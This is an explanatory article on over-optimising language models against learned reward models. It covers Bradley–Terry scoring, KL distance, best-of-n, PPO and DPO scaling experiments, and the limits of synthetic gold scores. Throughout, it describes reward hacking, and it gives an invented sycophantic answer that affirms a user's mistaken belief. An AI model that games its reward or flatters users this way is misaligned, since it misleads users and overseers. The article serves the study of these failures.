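# Over-optimisation of language models against learned preference proxies

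## Learned preference scores and how hard a model is pushed against them

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, draws one according to those probabilities, and repeats until the answer is complete. Developers first train the model on a very large body of writing, then train it further to be useful, which is called post-training. Since around 2020, an important part of post-training has relied on a learned stand-in for human preference. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The score is only a prediction, though, and in experiments real quality rises and then falls as training pushes the score higher. Researchers call this decline over-optimisation.

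Developers still train language models against learned preference scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on post-training, describes how they have added training on problems that a program can check, such as mathematics. The recipe for DeepSeek's R1 model, for instance, ends with a round that mixes checkable problems with learned preference scores. No such program exists for tasks like writing a letter of condolence or explaining a tax form.

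### From comparisons to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, gives two practical reasons for asking people to compare answers. Politeness and tone have no single correct version that a writer could supply for a model to copy, and most people find it much easier to choose between two drafts than to write the ideal one. The survey's running example comes from PRISM, a public dataset of people's reactions to chatbot answers. Someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", who left office in 2018. Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and suggests checking a recent source. The person prefers the second, longer answer. It is more up to date, more polite and more cautious, and the recorded choice doesn't show which of these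 qualities mattered.

The usual way to turn many such choices into a score is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and works like a rating system for players based on who beat whom. Each answer has a hidden strength, and the chance that answer A beats answer B is A's share of their combined strength, p_A/(p_A + p_B). Strengths have to be positive, which is awkward for a neural network, so the model writes each one as an exponential, p = exp(r), where the score r can be any number. Dividing top and bottom by exp(r_A) gives

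P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(r_B − r_A)).

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. Then exp(1 − 2) is about 0.37, and the probability that A is preferred to B is 1/1.37, or 73%. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of two points gives 88%, and a gap of three gives 95%. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%, because the probability depends only on the gap.

A reward model is a network that produces r for any prompt and answer. Lambert explains that engineers usually build one by adding a small layer to an existing language model. The layer reads the network's internal state at the end of the answer and returns one number. Training then reduces −log P(preferred answer beats rejected answer) over the recorded pairs. With the scores above, that loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, so the correction is larger when the rater makes the choice that the current scores treat as less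 likely.

The resulting number has no natural zero. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) shifted their scores so that human-written reference summaries averaged zero; other researchers set the untrained policy's average score to zero. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt also don't determine how scores for different prompts relate, because adding five points to every answer to one prompt changes no predicted choice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes a reward model as "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device".

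The basic model also assumes that one score per answer fits all raters. Liu and colleagues treat this as a serious simplification, since raters differ in expertise, attention and values, and the fitted score blends them. The Bradley–Terry form matters less. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a reward model only needs to put answers in the right order, which other kinds of classifier can also do. The right order is enough for a method that just picks the top answer, but reinforcement learning also responds to the size of the gaps between scores.

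### Measuring how far a model has moved

Researchers call the language model under optimisation the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and treat it as a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. Optimisation moves probability towards answers with high scores. The standard measure of how far it has moved is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. With π₀ for the starting policy and π for the optimised one,

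KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π₀(y)],

where the sum runs over all possible answers y to a prompt. Nobody can list all possible answers, so in practice engineers draw answers from the optimised policy, take the logarithm of how much more probable each has become, and average. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, each with probability one half at the start. If training moves them to 90% and 10%, the KL divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or 0.37 nats. If the two policies are swapped, it is 0.51 nats. KL divergence is therefore not a true distance, which would be the same in both directions, although Lambert notes that practitioners often call it a distance.

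OpenAI's 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives a way to interpret larger KL values. When a procedure draws answers until one falls within some acceptable set, its KL divergence is minus the natural logarithm of the chance that a single draw is acceptable. A filter that passes one answer in ten therefore has a KL divergence of 2.3 nats, and 10 nats corresponds to a filter that passes about one in 22,000.

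Most over-optimisation curves use d, the square root of the KL divergence, as their horizontal axis. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, chose it because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. With two possible answers, moving one answer's probability from 50% to 60% gives a KL divergence of 0.020 nats, and moving it from 50% to 70% gives 0.082, about four times as much for twice the shift. The value of d roughly doubles, from 0.14 to 0.29.

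### Three ways of optimising against preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the policy's weights so that its answers score higher. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and then fit a reward model to comparisons. The policy then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (classically proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) makes the high-scoring ones more probable in small steps. Training maximises the average reward minus β × KL(π‖π₀), so each nat of divergence from π₀ lowers the objective by β. According to Stiennon and colleagues, this penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its answers close to those on which the reward model was trained. Developers can optimise harder against the reward model by lowering β or training for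 longer.

Best-of-n sampling does not change the model's weights. The policy draws n answers to the prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the top one. Sampling and selection together define a new policy, with its own probabilities and distance from the original, and n determines how hard that policy is optimised against the reward model. The method takes more computing time because the model must write n answers for every one shown. OpenAI's post uses "rejection sampling" as another name for best-of-n, whereas Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, uses it for a procedure that also fine-tunes the model on the selected answers.

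Direct preference training does not use a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives the best-known version, DPO, from the RLHF objective. That objective has an exact solution, in which the optimised probability of an answer is proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β). Rearranging this shows that the reward equals β log[π(y)/π₀(y)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so the extra term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. Training can therefore fit the policy directly to the comparisons, using β log[π(y)/π₀(y)] as an implicit reward in place of the reward model's scores.

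Suppose DPO training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one. With β = 1, the implicit rewards differ by 1.39 and the predicted preference is 80%. With β = 0.1, the same change gives only 53%, so the policy has to move much further from its starting point to fit the same comparison.

### The distance that best-of-n covers

For best-of-n the KL divergence follows from n alone, by a formula that many of the experiments rely on:

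KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The derivation uses only how the answers rank by score. Each possible answer gets a position u on a scale from 0 (lowest score) to 1 (highest), spaced so that draws from the starting policy are uniformly distributed. The best of n draws falls below a given u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. The best draw therefore has density n × uⁿ⁻¹, compared with 1 for a single draw. The log of the ratio of these densities is log n + (n − 1) log u. Under the best draw's density, log u averages −1/n, so the log ratio averages log n − (n − 1)/n, which is the formula.

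| n | KL divergence (nats) | d |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 |

Going from 1,000 draws to 60,000 takes sixty times as much compute and adds about four nats of KL divergence. This is why OpenAI's post recommends best-of-n for small amounts of optimisation and reinforcement learning for larger amounts.

Strictly, the formula gives an upper bound on the divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, after several papers had used the formula as an equality, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extended the bound to a wider class of models. The formula can be too high when answers repeat. If a prompt has only two possible answers, equally likely at the start, then even choosing the better one every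 time gives a divergence of only log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n becomes, while the formula already gives 1.8 at n = 16. The approximation is good when the n draws are unlikely to contain the same answer twice. This is usually true of paragraphs of free text but often not of one-word or multiple-choice answers, so an experiment that scores short factual answers should estimate the divergence from the probabilities themselves.

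Gao and colleagues also warn against using KL divergence, the horizontal axis, to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. A policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, for example by switching from British to American spelling, which adds nats without changing any score that ignores spelling. A small, well-aimed change can alter the score a lot while adding few nats. The axis is therefore informative within one method, but it is not a useful common scale for comparing a best-of-n curve with an RLHF curve.

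### What the score stands for

The proxy reward is the learned score that training or selection maximises. The gold reward is whatever an experiment treats as the truth, often a larger reward model standing in for people. Neither is the same as what people want from an answer. Stiennon and colleagues were unusually explicit about their chain of substitutes. Their target was summary quality by the researchers' own judgement. They hired labellers because they could not make enough comparisons themselves, and they trained a reward model because labellers could not score every summary during training. Each substitute can miss part of what it stands in for. OpenAI's post says that even human preferences may miss "what we really care about", but sets the problem aside to keep the mathematics clean. In *Lecture 9* of the course that accompanies the book, Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy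 for a proxy".

Over-optimisation is the regime in which further increases in the proxy reward lower true quality. When both are rising but the proxy reward rises faster, it overstates the gain, but more optimisation still helps, so a gap between the two alone is not over-optimisation.

Over-optimisation differs from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and so improves on them while getting worse, on the same measure, on fresh ones. In over-optimisation, as Lambert stresses, the policy gets better at earning the proxy reward on both old and new prompts, while a different measure gets worse. Testing the policy on held-out prompts with the same reward model will therefore miss the problem. Overfitting can still contribute, because a reward model that has overfitted its comparisons is a worse proxy, but one that hasn't overfitted could still be a poor proxy if it learned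 from raters who liked the wrong things.

The general principle is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

### Tone and content

Tone is how an answer sounds, including its warmth, confidence, length and formatting. Content is what it asserts, which someone can check. Warmth, the part of tone that has drawn the most attention, is how strongly an answer leads a reader to infer friendly intent.

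Suppose a user asks, "Does pasta take longer to cook in the mountains because water boils at a higher temperature up there?" A correct, cold answer would be, "No. Water boils at a lower temperature at altitude, so pasta cooks more slowly." A correct, warm answer would be, "Good thing to wonder about, and a slow dinner is no fun after a long walk! It's actually the other way round: water boils at a lower temperature up there, so give the pasta a few extra minutes." A wrong, warm answer would be, "You've worked it out, well done! The water has to get hotter before it boils, so everything takes longer." The last answer is also an example of sycophancy, which means affirming a user's stated belief whether or not it is correct.

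A reward model combines qualities such as correctness and warmth into a single score. In an invented example, raters' choices lead it to give 1 point for correctness and 1.5 for warmth. A cold, correct answer then scores 1, a warm, wrong one 1.5, and a warm, correct one 2.5. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the warm, wrong answer has a 62% chance of being preferred to the cold, correct one. But the warm, correct answer scores highest, so a preference for warmth does not by itself make optimisation harmful to correctness. Harm requires a further condition, such as a question whose true answer is unwelcome, or one where the model can easily produce a friendly answer but not a correct one.

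Tone and content overlap when an answer expresses confidence. "It may be lower" sounds less sure than "it is lower", and it also claims less. "Calibration" has two meanings here. Reward calibration means correcting a reward model's scores so that they track quality rather than a feature such as length. Confidence calibration is the match between how sure a model says it is and how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. A reward model could be well calibrated for length and still favour answers that sound surer than they should.

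## Experiments in which a large reward model stands in for people

Finding where over-optimisation begins requires measuring true quality at many points during optimisation, then repeating the measurements for other reward models. This is expensive with human raters, because neighbouring points differ only slightly and it takes many comparisons to tell a small difference from noise. In 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the raters with a large reward model. It labelled the comparisons used to train smaller reward models and scored the optimised answers. Its score, the gold reward, served as the measure of true quality and cost little to compute.

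### How the experiment worked

The experimental conditions came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to train GPT-3 to follow written instructions. The starting policies were GPT-3 models fine-tuned on human demonstrations. They usually had 1.2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold model.

The policy wrote two answers to each prompt, and the one with the higher gold score was labelled as preferred, however narrow the margin. This made the labels much less noisy than human ones. Gao and colleagues made 100,000 of these comparisons, kept a tenth for testing, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They left out two even smaller models because these did little better than guessing.

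The team then optimised against each proxy, using best-of-n and PPO, and tracked the gold score of the resulting answers. The PPO runs had no KL penalty, except in one experiment that tested the penalty. The team shifted all scores so that the starting policy averages zero, and divided gold scores by their standard deviation.

OpenAI's post describes a way to estimate the whole best-of-n curve from one pool of answers per prompt. Suppose the policy has written three answers and the proxy has ranked them. Of the three possible pairs, the top answer ranks higher in two, the middle answer in one, and the bottom answer in none. The estimated gold score for best-of-2 is therefore two thirds of the top answer's gold score plus one third of the middle answer's. The same counting works for any n up to the size of the pool.

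### The two fitted curves

With d for the square root of the KL divergence and R for the average gold score, Gao and colleagues fitted these formulas:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The values of α and β depend on the method and the proxy. In both formulas, α sets a constant gain per unit of distance, and the β term reduces that gain by more as the policy moves further out.

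The best-of-n formula expands to αd − βd². Its slope, α − 2βd, is zero at d = α/2β, where the gold score peaks at α²/4β. (One caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but that is the value of d at the peak.) The score returns to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the value of d at the peak and four times the KL divergence.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. It returns to zero at d = exp(α/β), about 2.7 times as far out.

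If α = 1 and β = 0.25 (values invented for illustration), the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats, which corresponds to n of about 147. It returns to zero at d = 4, or 16 nats.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Gold score R (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 0 |

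This curve stays within about a tenth of its maximum score between 16 and 1,000 draws. An experiment that ended at n = 1,000 would show only the start of a decline, and several different formulas could fit its results equally well.

Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using data only up to n = 1,000. When they later ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, the formula accurately predicted the new gold scores. This is the paper's best evidence that the formula holds beyond the data used to choose it.

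The formula for reinforcement learning has weaker support. The team fitted it to the early part of each run and checked it against the later part, but they had already seen the later data when they chose the formula. It also can't be right near d = 0, where its slope becomes infinite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes this, but the altered formula extrapolated substantially worse.

The predicted peak for reinforcement learning is also very sensitive to the coefficients, because it depends exponentially on α/β. With the invented values above, it would fall at d = 20, or about 400 nats. Doubling β to 0.5 would lower it to 7.4 nats, whereas the same change would move the best-of-n peak only from 4 nats to 1. A modest error in a fitted β could therefore put the predicted peak of a PPO run far from the actual one.

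Gao and colleagues had less success fitting the proxy's own score. It rose roughly in a straight line against d, but curved enough that a straight-line fit predicted it poorly, and their fits underestimated it at large distances. A developer who could see only the proxy score would see it keep rising after the gold score had started to fall.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, qualitatively reproduced the general pattern outside OpenAI with openly available models. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, their proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences supplied the gold score. They ran best-of-n with up to 12,500 draws, or 8.4 nats. This took about 700 hours on a high-end graphics processor for 1,000 prompts, which helps explain why few groups have gone as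 far as 60,000 draws.

### Proxy size, data and policy size

Larger proxies led to higher gold scores. With 90,000 training comparisons and a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the parameter count. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every proxy, and only β fell as the proxies grew. A larger proxy therefore reduced the loss that eventually overtakes the steady gain, without changing the gain itself. Because these trends were smooth, the team could predict the best gold score attainable with a proxy from its size.

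More comparisons also helped, though the trend was less regular. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2), and training on 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss only to 0.686. Going over the same 2,000 comparisons four times gave a loss of 0.684 and did not improve the gold score. Training once on 8,000 different comparisons gave a loss of 0.655 and a substantially better gold score, so the improvement came from the new examples rather than from extra training steps.

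Above that threshold, every proxy improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Gao and colleagues were surprised that larger proxies didn't need less data to pass the threshold. They noted that this contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal results and might be peculiar to their set-up. They also suspected that proxies with the same loss on fresh comparisons would be equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size and how much data they were trained on, but found only weak evidence for this.

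Gao and colleagues found that the size of the policy mattered less than they had expected. A more capable policy might be better at finding a reward model's mistakes, and so might reach its peak gold score sooner. They compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The larger policy began with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both models are very small by 2026 standards. Gao and colleagues also warned that a policy capable of deliberately manipulating its reward model could break the pattern.

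### Why nats do not compare across optimisers

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach the same gold score and before the gold score started to fall. The two methods accumulate divergence differently, so KL divergence is not a common scale for comparing them, and the later peak does not show that reinforcement learning is safer. Best-of-n picks among answers that the starting policy already produces. PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm, updates the policy repeatedly, with each update building on the last, and without a penalty its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

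Gao and colleagues therefore tried using the proxy score, which both methods optimise, as the horizontal axis. The two sets of curves then looked much more alike, though not identical. Early on, reinforcement learning needed a larger rise in the proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, but it later reached a higher peak gold score.

OpenAI's earlier rule of thumb was that, in tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning could typically go to about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. That figure applies to particular reward models under one kind of training, so it shouldn't serve as a safe limit for best-of-n.

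### What the KL penalty did

Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each, and plotted the gold score against KL divergence. The curves for different penalties coincided. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller KL divergence, but the gold score there was the same as in an unpenalised run at the same divergence, so the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

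At a given KL divergence, penalised runs had higher proxy scores than unpenalised runs but no better gold scores, so the gap between the two scores was wider. Penalised training and early stopping must therefore have produced different policies with the same gold score. The paper's first author, leogao, guessed in a forum discussion that this had to do with the extra steps a penalised run takes to reach the same KL divergence, but had no firm explanation.

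According to leogao, the team had less confidence in this result than in the rest of the paper, and the same pattern appeared in other environments but not always under other training settings. PPO also has a built-in limit on how far each update can move the policy from its recent version. This limit seemed to reduce over-optimisation more than an explicit penalty did, and Gao and colleagues did not know why.

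Coste and colleagues later found that a penalty with a β of 0.2 was large enough to prevent the decline in gold score when they optimised a single proxy trained on noisy labels, but it also considerably lowered the final gold score. This is consistent with the early-stopping account, since a strong penalty can halt a policy before it has made all the available gains. Gao and colleagues saw no measurable increase in the gold score at a given distance, which a penalty would have to produce to improve the trade-off.

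The formula for reinforcement learning suggests another approach, which is to keep replacing the reward model. Suppose developers cover the distance d in k equal rounds and train a new proxy on fresh comparisons before each one. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, each round contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Compared with a single round, the gain is βd log k. The α term doesn't change, so new comparisons would reduce only the part of the loss that β describes. Gao and colleagues calculated this gain but did not run the experiment. They acknowledge that the formula must fail at some point, because the gain grows without limit as k increases.

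### How much optimisation a given amount of data supports

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, set out to supply one. They write M for the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K for the KL divergence that the policy may use. Their law puts the achievable gain in gold reward roughly in proportion to

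√min(log M, K).

When K is smaller than log M, the policy has not yet moved far enough to use all the information in the comparisons. Once K exceeds log M, the amount of data limits the gain, and further optimisation brings no more improvement.

The law comes from a simple mathematical model in which a huge stock of possible answers have gold scores drawn independently from a bell curve. For each prompt, some fraction p of the answers are relevant. M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers and give no information about the others, so at best the data can identify the best relevant answer among those 2M. The best of many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. The best of 1,000 averages 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million only 4.9. This slow growth produces the square root of log M in the law. A separate argument limits the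 gain from K. Aouad and colleagues also proved that a suitable choice of comparisons and proxy achieves gains of the same order as the law's upper limit, even when the labels are noisy.

Their experiment follows Gao's plan with newer and larger models. The gold model was a 70-billion-parameter reward model from Nvidia's Nemotron series, and the proxies were Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, a fixed policy wrote 600 answers, which made 300 pairs. Training sets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The team then tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. They recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached at any n up to 8,192, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8 nats from the fixed policy.

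For ten versions of the smallest proxy with clean labels, a straight line in √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peak scores (R² = 0.992), compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. Across all three proxy sizes with clean labels, √log M accounted for 97.0% to 99.2% of the variation. When the team drew labels at random from the Bradley–Terry formula, which changed about a third of them, the range was 94.7% to 96.3%.

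These numbers strongly support slow, logarithmic growth but only modestly support the square root. A line in log M, with no square root, accounted for 99.0% in the first case, and with noisy labels it fit marginally better than the proposed law for the smallest proxy. The two forms are hard to distinguish because log M only doubles as M goes from 600 to 300,000, and over that range its square root is almost linear in log M. Statistical tests did favour the square root for the two larger proxies with clean labels, but distinguishing the forms more decisively would require a much wider range of M.

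The fits also test only the part of the law that describes how the height of each peak varies with M, not the whole curve, the position of the peak, or the joint dependence on M and K. Aouad and colleagues enlarged the training set by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so M and the variety of prompts grew together. Collecting ten times as many comparisons on the same prompts might help less. As a second form of optimisation, they reweighted the 8,192 answers to approximate the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, and the fits were almost the same. They did not train a policy, so it remains open whether PPO would show the same dependence on data.

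The fit is close over a range that begins at 600 comparisons, so a flat stretch like the one Gao and colleagues saw below 2,000 in the earlier experiment is unlikely. This may be because the Qwen3 models are better than GPT-3 at learning from a small number of comparisons.

The practical advice for developers is to increase K in step with log(pM). Ten times as many comparisons would then justify raising K by about 2.3 nats, or taking about ten times as many draws for best-of-n. This advice rests on the mathematical model, since the experiments did not fit the best value of K.

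### Why one law levels off and the other falls

Gao's formulas rise and then fall, while √min(log M, K) rises and then stays flat. The two are compatible because they describe different quantities. Gao and colleagues measured the gold score of a policy that has gone a given distance. Aouad and colleagues studied the best gold score available to a policy that may go up to a given distance but can stop sooner. In the invented example above, best-of-n scores 0.66 at 10 nats, but a developer allowed up to 10 nats could stop at 4 and score 1.00. Raising the limit to 12 or 16 would leave that best score unchanged. The best achievable score therefore levels off at the peak, even though the curve itself falls. Aouad and colleagues' measurements reflect this because they recorded only the peak for each proxy.

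Their mathematical model includes a proxy for which the curve never falls. This proxy gives each answer its expected gold score given the comparisons, so an answer about which the comparisons provide no information gets an average score. Optimising harder against this proxy may bring no further gain, but on average it does no harm. A trained reward model lacks this guarantee because it can give a very high score to an answer unlike anything in its training data. Under strong optimisation, the policy will find such answers, and the curve then declines where it would otherwise have stayed flat.

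*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), drawing on an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, lists four possible courses for true quality as optimisation increases: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, an immediate decline, and a decline followed by a recovery. The paper gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Its scores are all wrong, but it ranks answers perfectly, so best-of-n can never make them worse on average. The course depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the answers that optimisation selects, so knowing that a proxy is imperfect is not enough to predict a hump.

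### What a synthetic gold score cannot show

Gao and colleagues print a sample of best-of-n answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a single draw, the policy produces a ramble about mussels, which has a gold score of −0.52. At n = 10, the selected answer is "A sponge", which is correct and scores 0.48. At n = 100, it is a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000, it is a description of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55.

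The tornado answer is a clear case of over-optimisation, since the proxy score went up and the gold score went down. The gold model rates the pothole answer above the right one, so the experiment records an improvement where most people would see a mistake. One riddle is weak evidence, and Gao and colleagues point out that single questions don't follow the smooth average curve. But it illustrates what they call the main limitation of their work, which is that the experiment captures the mismatch between the proxy and the gold model but not any mismatch between the gold model and what people want.

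In the forum discussion, leogao distinguished three gaps. A reward model may be unreliable on answers unlike those in its training data, it may not fully capture the training data, and the data may not reflect what people intended, for example because raters chose answers that only looked good. A synthetic experiment can measure the first two. It sets the third to zero by design, although leogao thought the third might well contain most of the difficulty. This omission matters for questions about tone. If human raters tend to prefer a friendly wrong answer to a blunt correct one, a gold model trained on their choices can learn the same preference and score the friendly wrong answer higher.

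In the published version of their paper, Gao and colleagues add that their method gives only a lower bound on over-optimisation, and that the underestimate probably gets worse as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. Similar models are likely to make similar mistakes, and the method can't detect mistakes that the proxy and gold model share. Their largest proxy had half as many parameters as the gold model and belonged to the same family, so part of the finding that larger proxies are more robust to over-optimisation could reflect growing resemblance to the gold model rather than better prediction of human preferences. The design of Aouad and colleagues is less exposed to this problem, since their largest proxy was a seventeenth of the gold model's size and came from a different developer.

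One way to check a synthetic gold score is to use a task with right answers. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, did so with 500 mathematics problems and 14 openly available reward models. They ran best-of-n up to 1,024 draws and measured true quality in two ways, by the score of a strong reward model and by whether the final answer was correct. They then summarised each reward model's behaviour in one number, the degree of over-optimisation:

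γ = (area between the proxy and gold curves) ÷ (area under the gold curve),

where both curves are fits of Gao's best-of-n formula. A reward model with γ near zero gives a proxy curve that closely follows true quality.

Reward models with low γ tended to produce better policies, both with best-of-n and with PPO, where γ accounted for more than 70% of the variation in results. Scores on existing reward-model benchmarks predicted those results only weakly. Conclusions based on the strong reward model's scores were broadly similar to those based on correct answers, which gives some support for using synthetic gold scores. However, this evidence is limited to mathematics and to a gold model that Kim and colleagues chose because it was the best of the group at picking correct solutions. A gold model for advice or condolence could not be chosen this way, because there is no answer key.

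Despite its name, γ can be positive even when the gold score has not declined. Suppose the gold curve is the invented one from the table and the proxy score equals d. From d = 0 to d = 2, the area under the gold curve is 1.33 and the area under the proxy line is 2, so γ is 0.5, even though the gold score rises throughout that range and peaks at d = 2. A high γ can mean either that the proxy score overstates a real improvement or that optimising against the reward model has made the answers worse, and γ alone doesn't show which.

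Measuring γ takes more than 500,000 generated answers per reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for a less demanding test that would predict it. In a common format, the reward model chooses between a correct solution by a person and a wrong one by GPT-4. Results in this format had almost no relation to γ, partly because the human solutions were much shorter, so a reward model could pass or fail because it favoured longer or shorter answers. The team then had a model rewrite the human solutions step by step and compared each with wrong answers from several different models. This version predicted γ far better, with r² (the share of variation explained) above 0.8 in the best designs.

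But the tests that best predicted γ were not the best at predicting PPO results. One design with an r² close to 0.9 for γ had an r² of only 0.74 for PPO results, while another design had 0.83. Kim and colleagues saw this as Goodhart's law in their own benchmark, and advise developers to use γ to check a test of reward models, but not to make it the target.

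## The same test with other training methods and with countermeasures

Best-of-n and PPO both optimise against a separate reward model and can find answers that it scores too highly. Direct preference training fits the policy straight to the recorded comparisons, so no reward model scores new answers. Experiments in 2024 still found the same rise and fall with this method.

### Direct preference training

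Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained openly available Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using 92,000 human comparisons between summaries. They tried DPO and two related methods, SLiC and IPO. All three compute a margin m, the amount by which the implicit reward of the preferred answer exceeds that of the rejected one, but they turn it into a loss differently:

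| Method | Loss for a margin of m |
|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + exp(−m)) |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − m) |
| IPO | (m − 1)² |

The DPO loss keeps shrinking as the margin grows, whereas the SLiC loss stays at zero once the margin reaches 1, and the IPO loss rises again above 1.

The team ran each method with seven values of β. A smaller β lets the policy move further from its starting point. GPT-4 compared the policy's summaries of 256 posts with human-written ones, and the team used the policy's win rate in place of a gold score.

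With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Loosely constrained runs often did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse as the divergence kept growing. At that stage the model had trained on each comparison at most once, so repeated training on the same examples can't have caused the decline.

The 1-billion-parameter model began to decline almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Gao and colleagues had found that policy size hardly mattered, but in direct preference training the policy also supplies the implicit reward, so a larger policy is also a larger proxy. In their experiments, larger proxies were less prone to over-optimisation.

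The win rates support a hump-shaped curve when plotted against d, the square root of the KL divergence, but they don't show which formula describes it. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β log d), fitted them with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. This is limited support for the formula, because a quadratic in KL contains d² and d⁴ but no term in d, so it can't follow a steep early rise. A quadratic in d, the shape of Gao's best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula.

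The gold measure also differs from Gao's. Gao's gold model both labelled the comparisons and judged the results, whereas here people labelled the comparisons and GPT-4 judged the results. Some of the decline could therefore come from GPT-4 judging differently from the raters.

A policy can over-optimise even when no reward model scores its new answers, because the DPO loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two compared answers have changed relative to each other. Suppose answers A and B start out equally probable and raters split evenly between them. The loss is then at its minimum whenever the policy gives A and B equal probability, whether that is 50% each or 1% each with the remaining 98% on an answer C that no rater saw. Rafailov and colleagues trained a small network on an artificial problem with a single comparison, and all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences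 outside the data.

Length could have explained the decline, because models trained with DPO tend to write longer and longer answers. To test this, the team added a length penalty to the training of the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The win rate still rose and then fell, and the penalty may have made the decline worse. At small KL divergences, the penalised model also did worse than the ordinary one. Length accounted for more of the implicit reward in weaker models and in those held close to their starting point.

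The usual training statistics did not help detect over-optimisation either. For DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward's accuracy at predicting preferences had little or no relation to the win rate. For IPO, the two were weakly related, but only because larger models did better on both.

The eventual decline is common across training methods, but the largest IPO model largely avoided it over the range tested, and some flawed scores still rank answers correctly. This evidence supports a weaker claim than the one in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, where Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call the decline "a structural guarantee" of optimising a flawed score.

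### Fresh reward models between rounds

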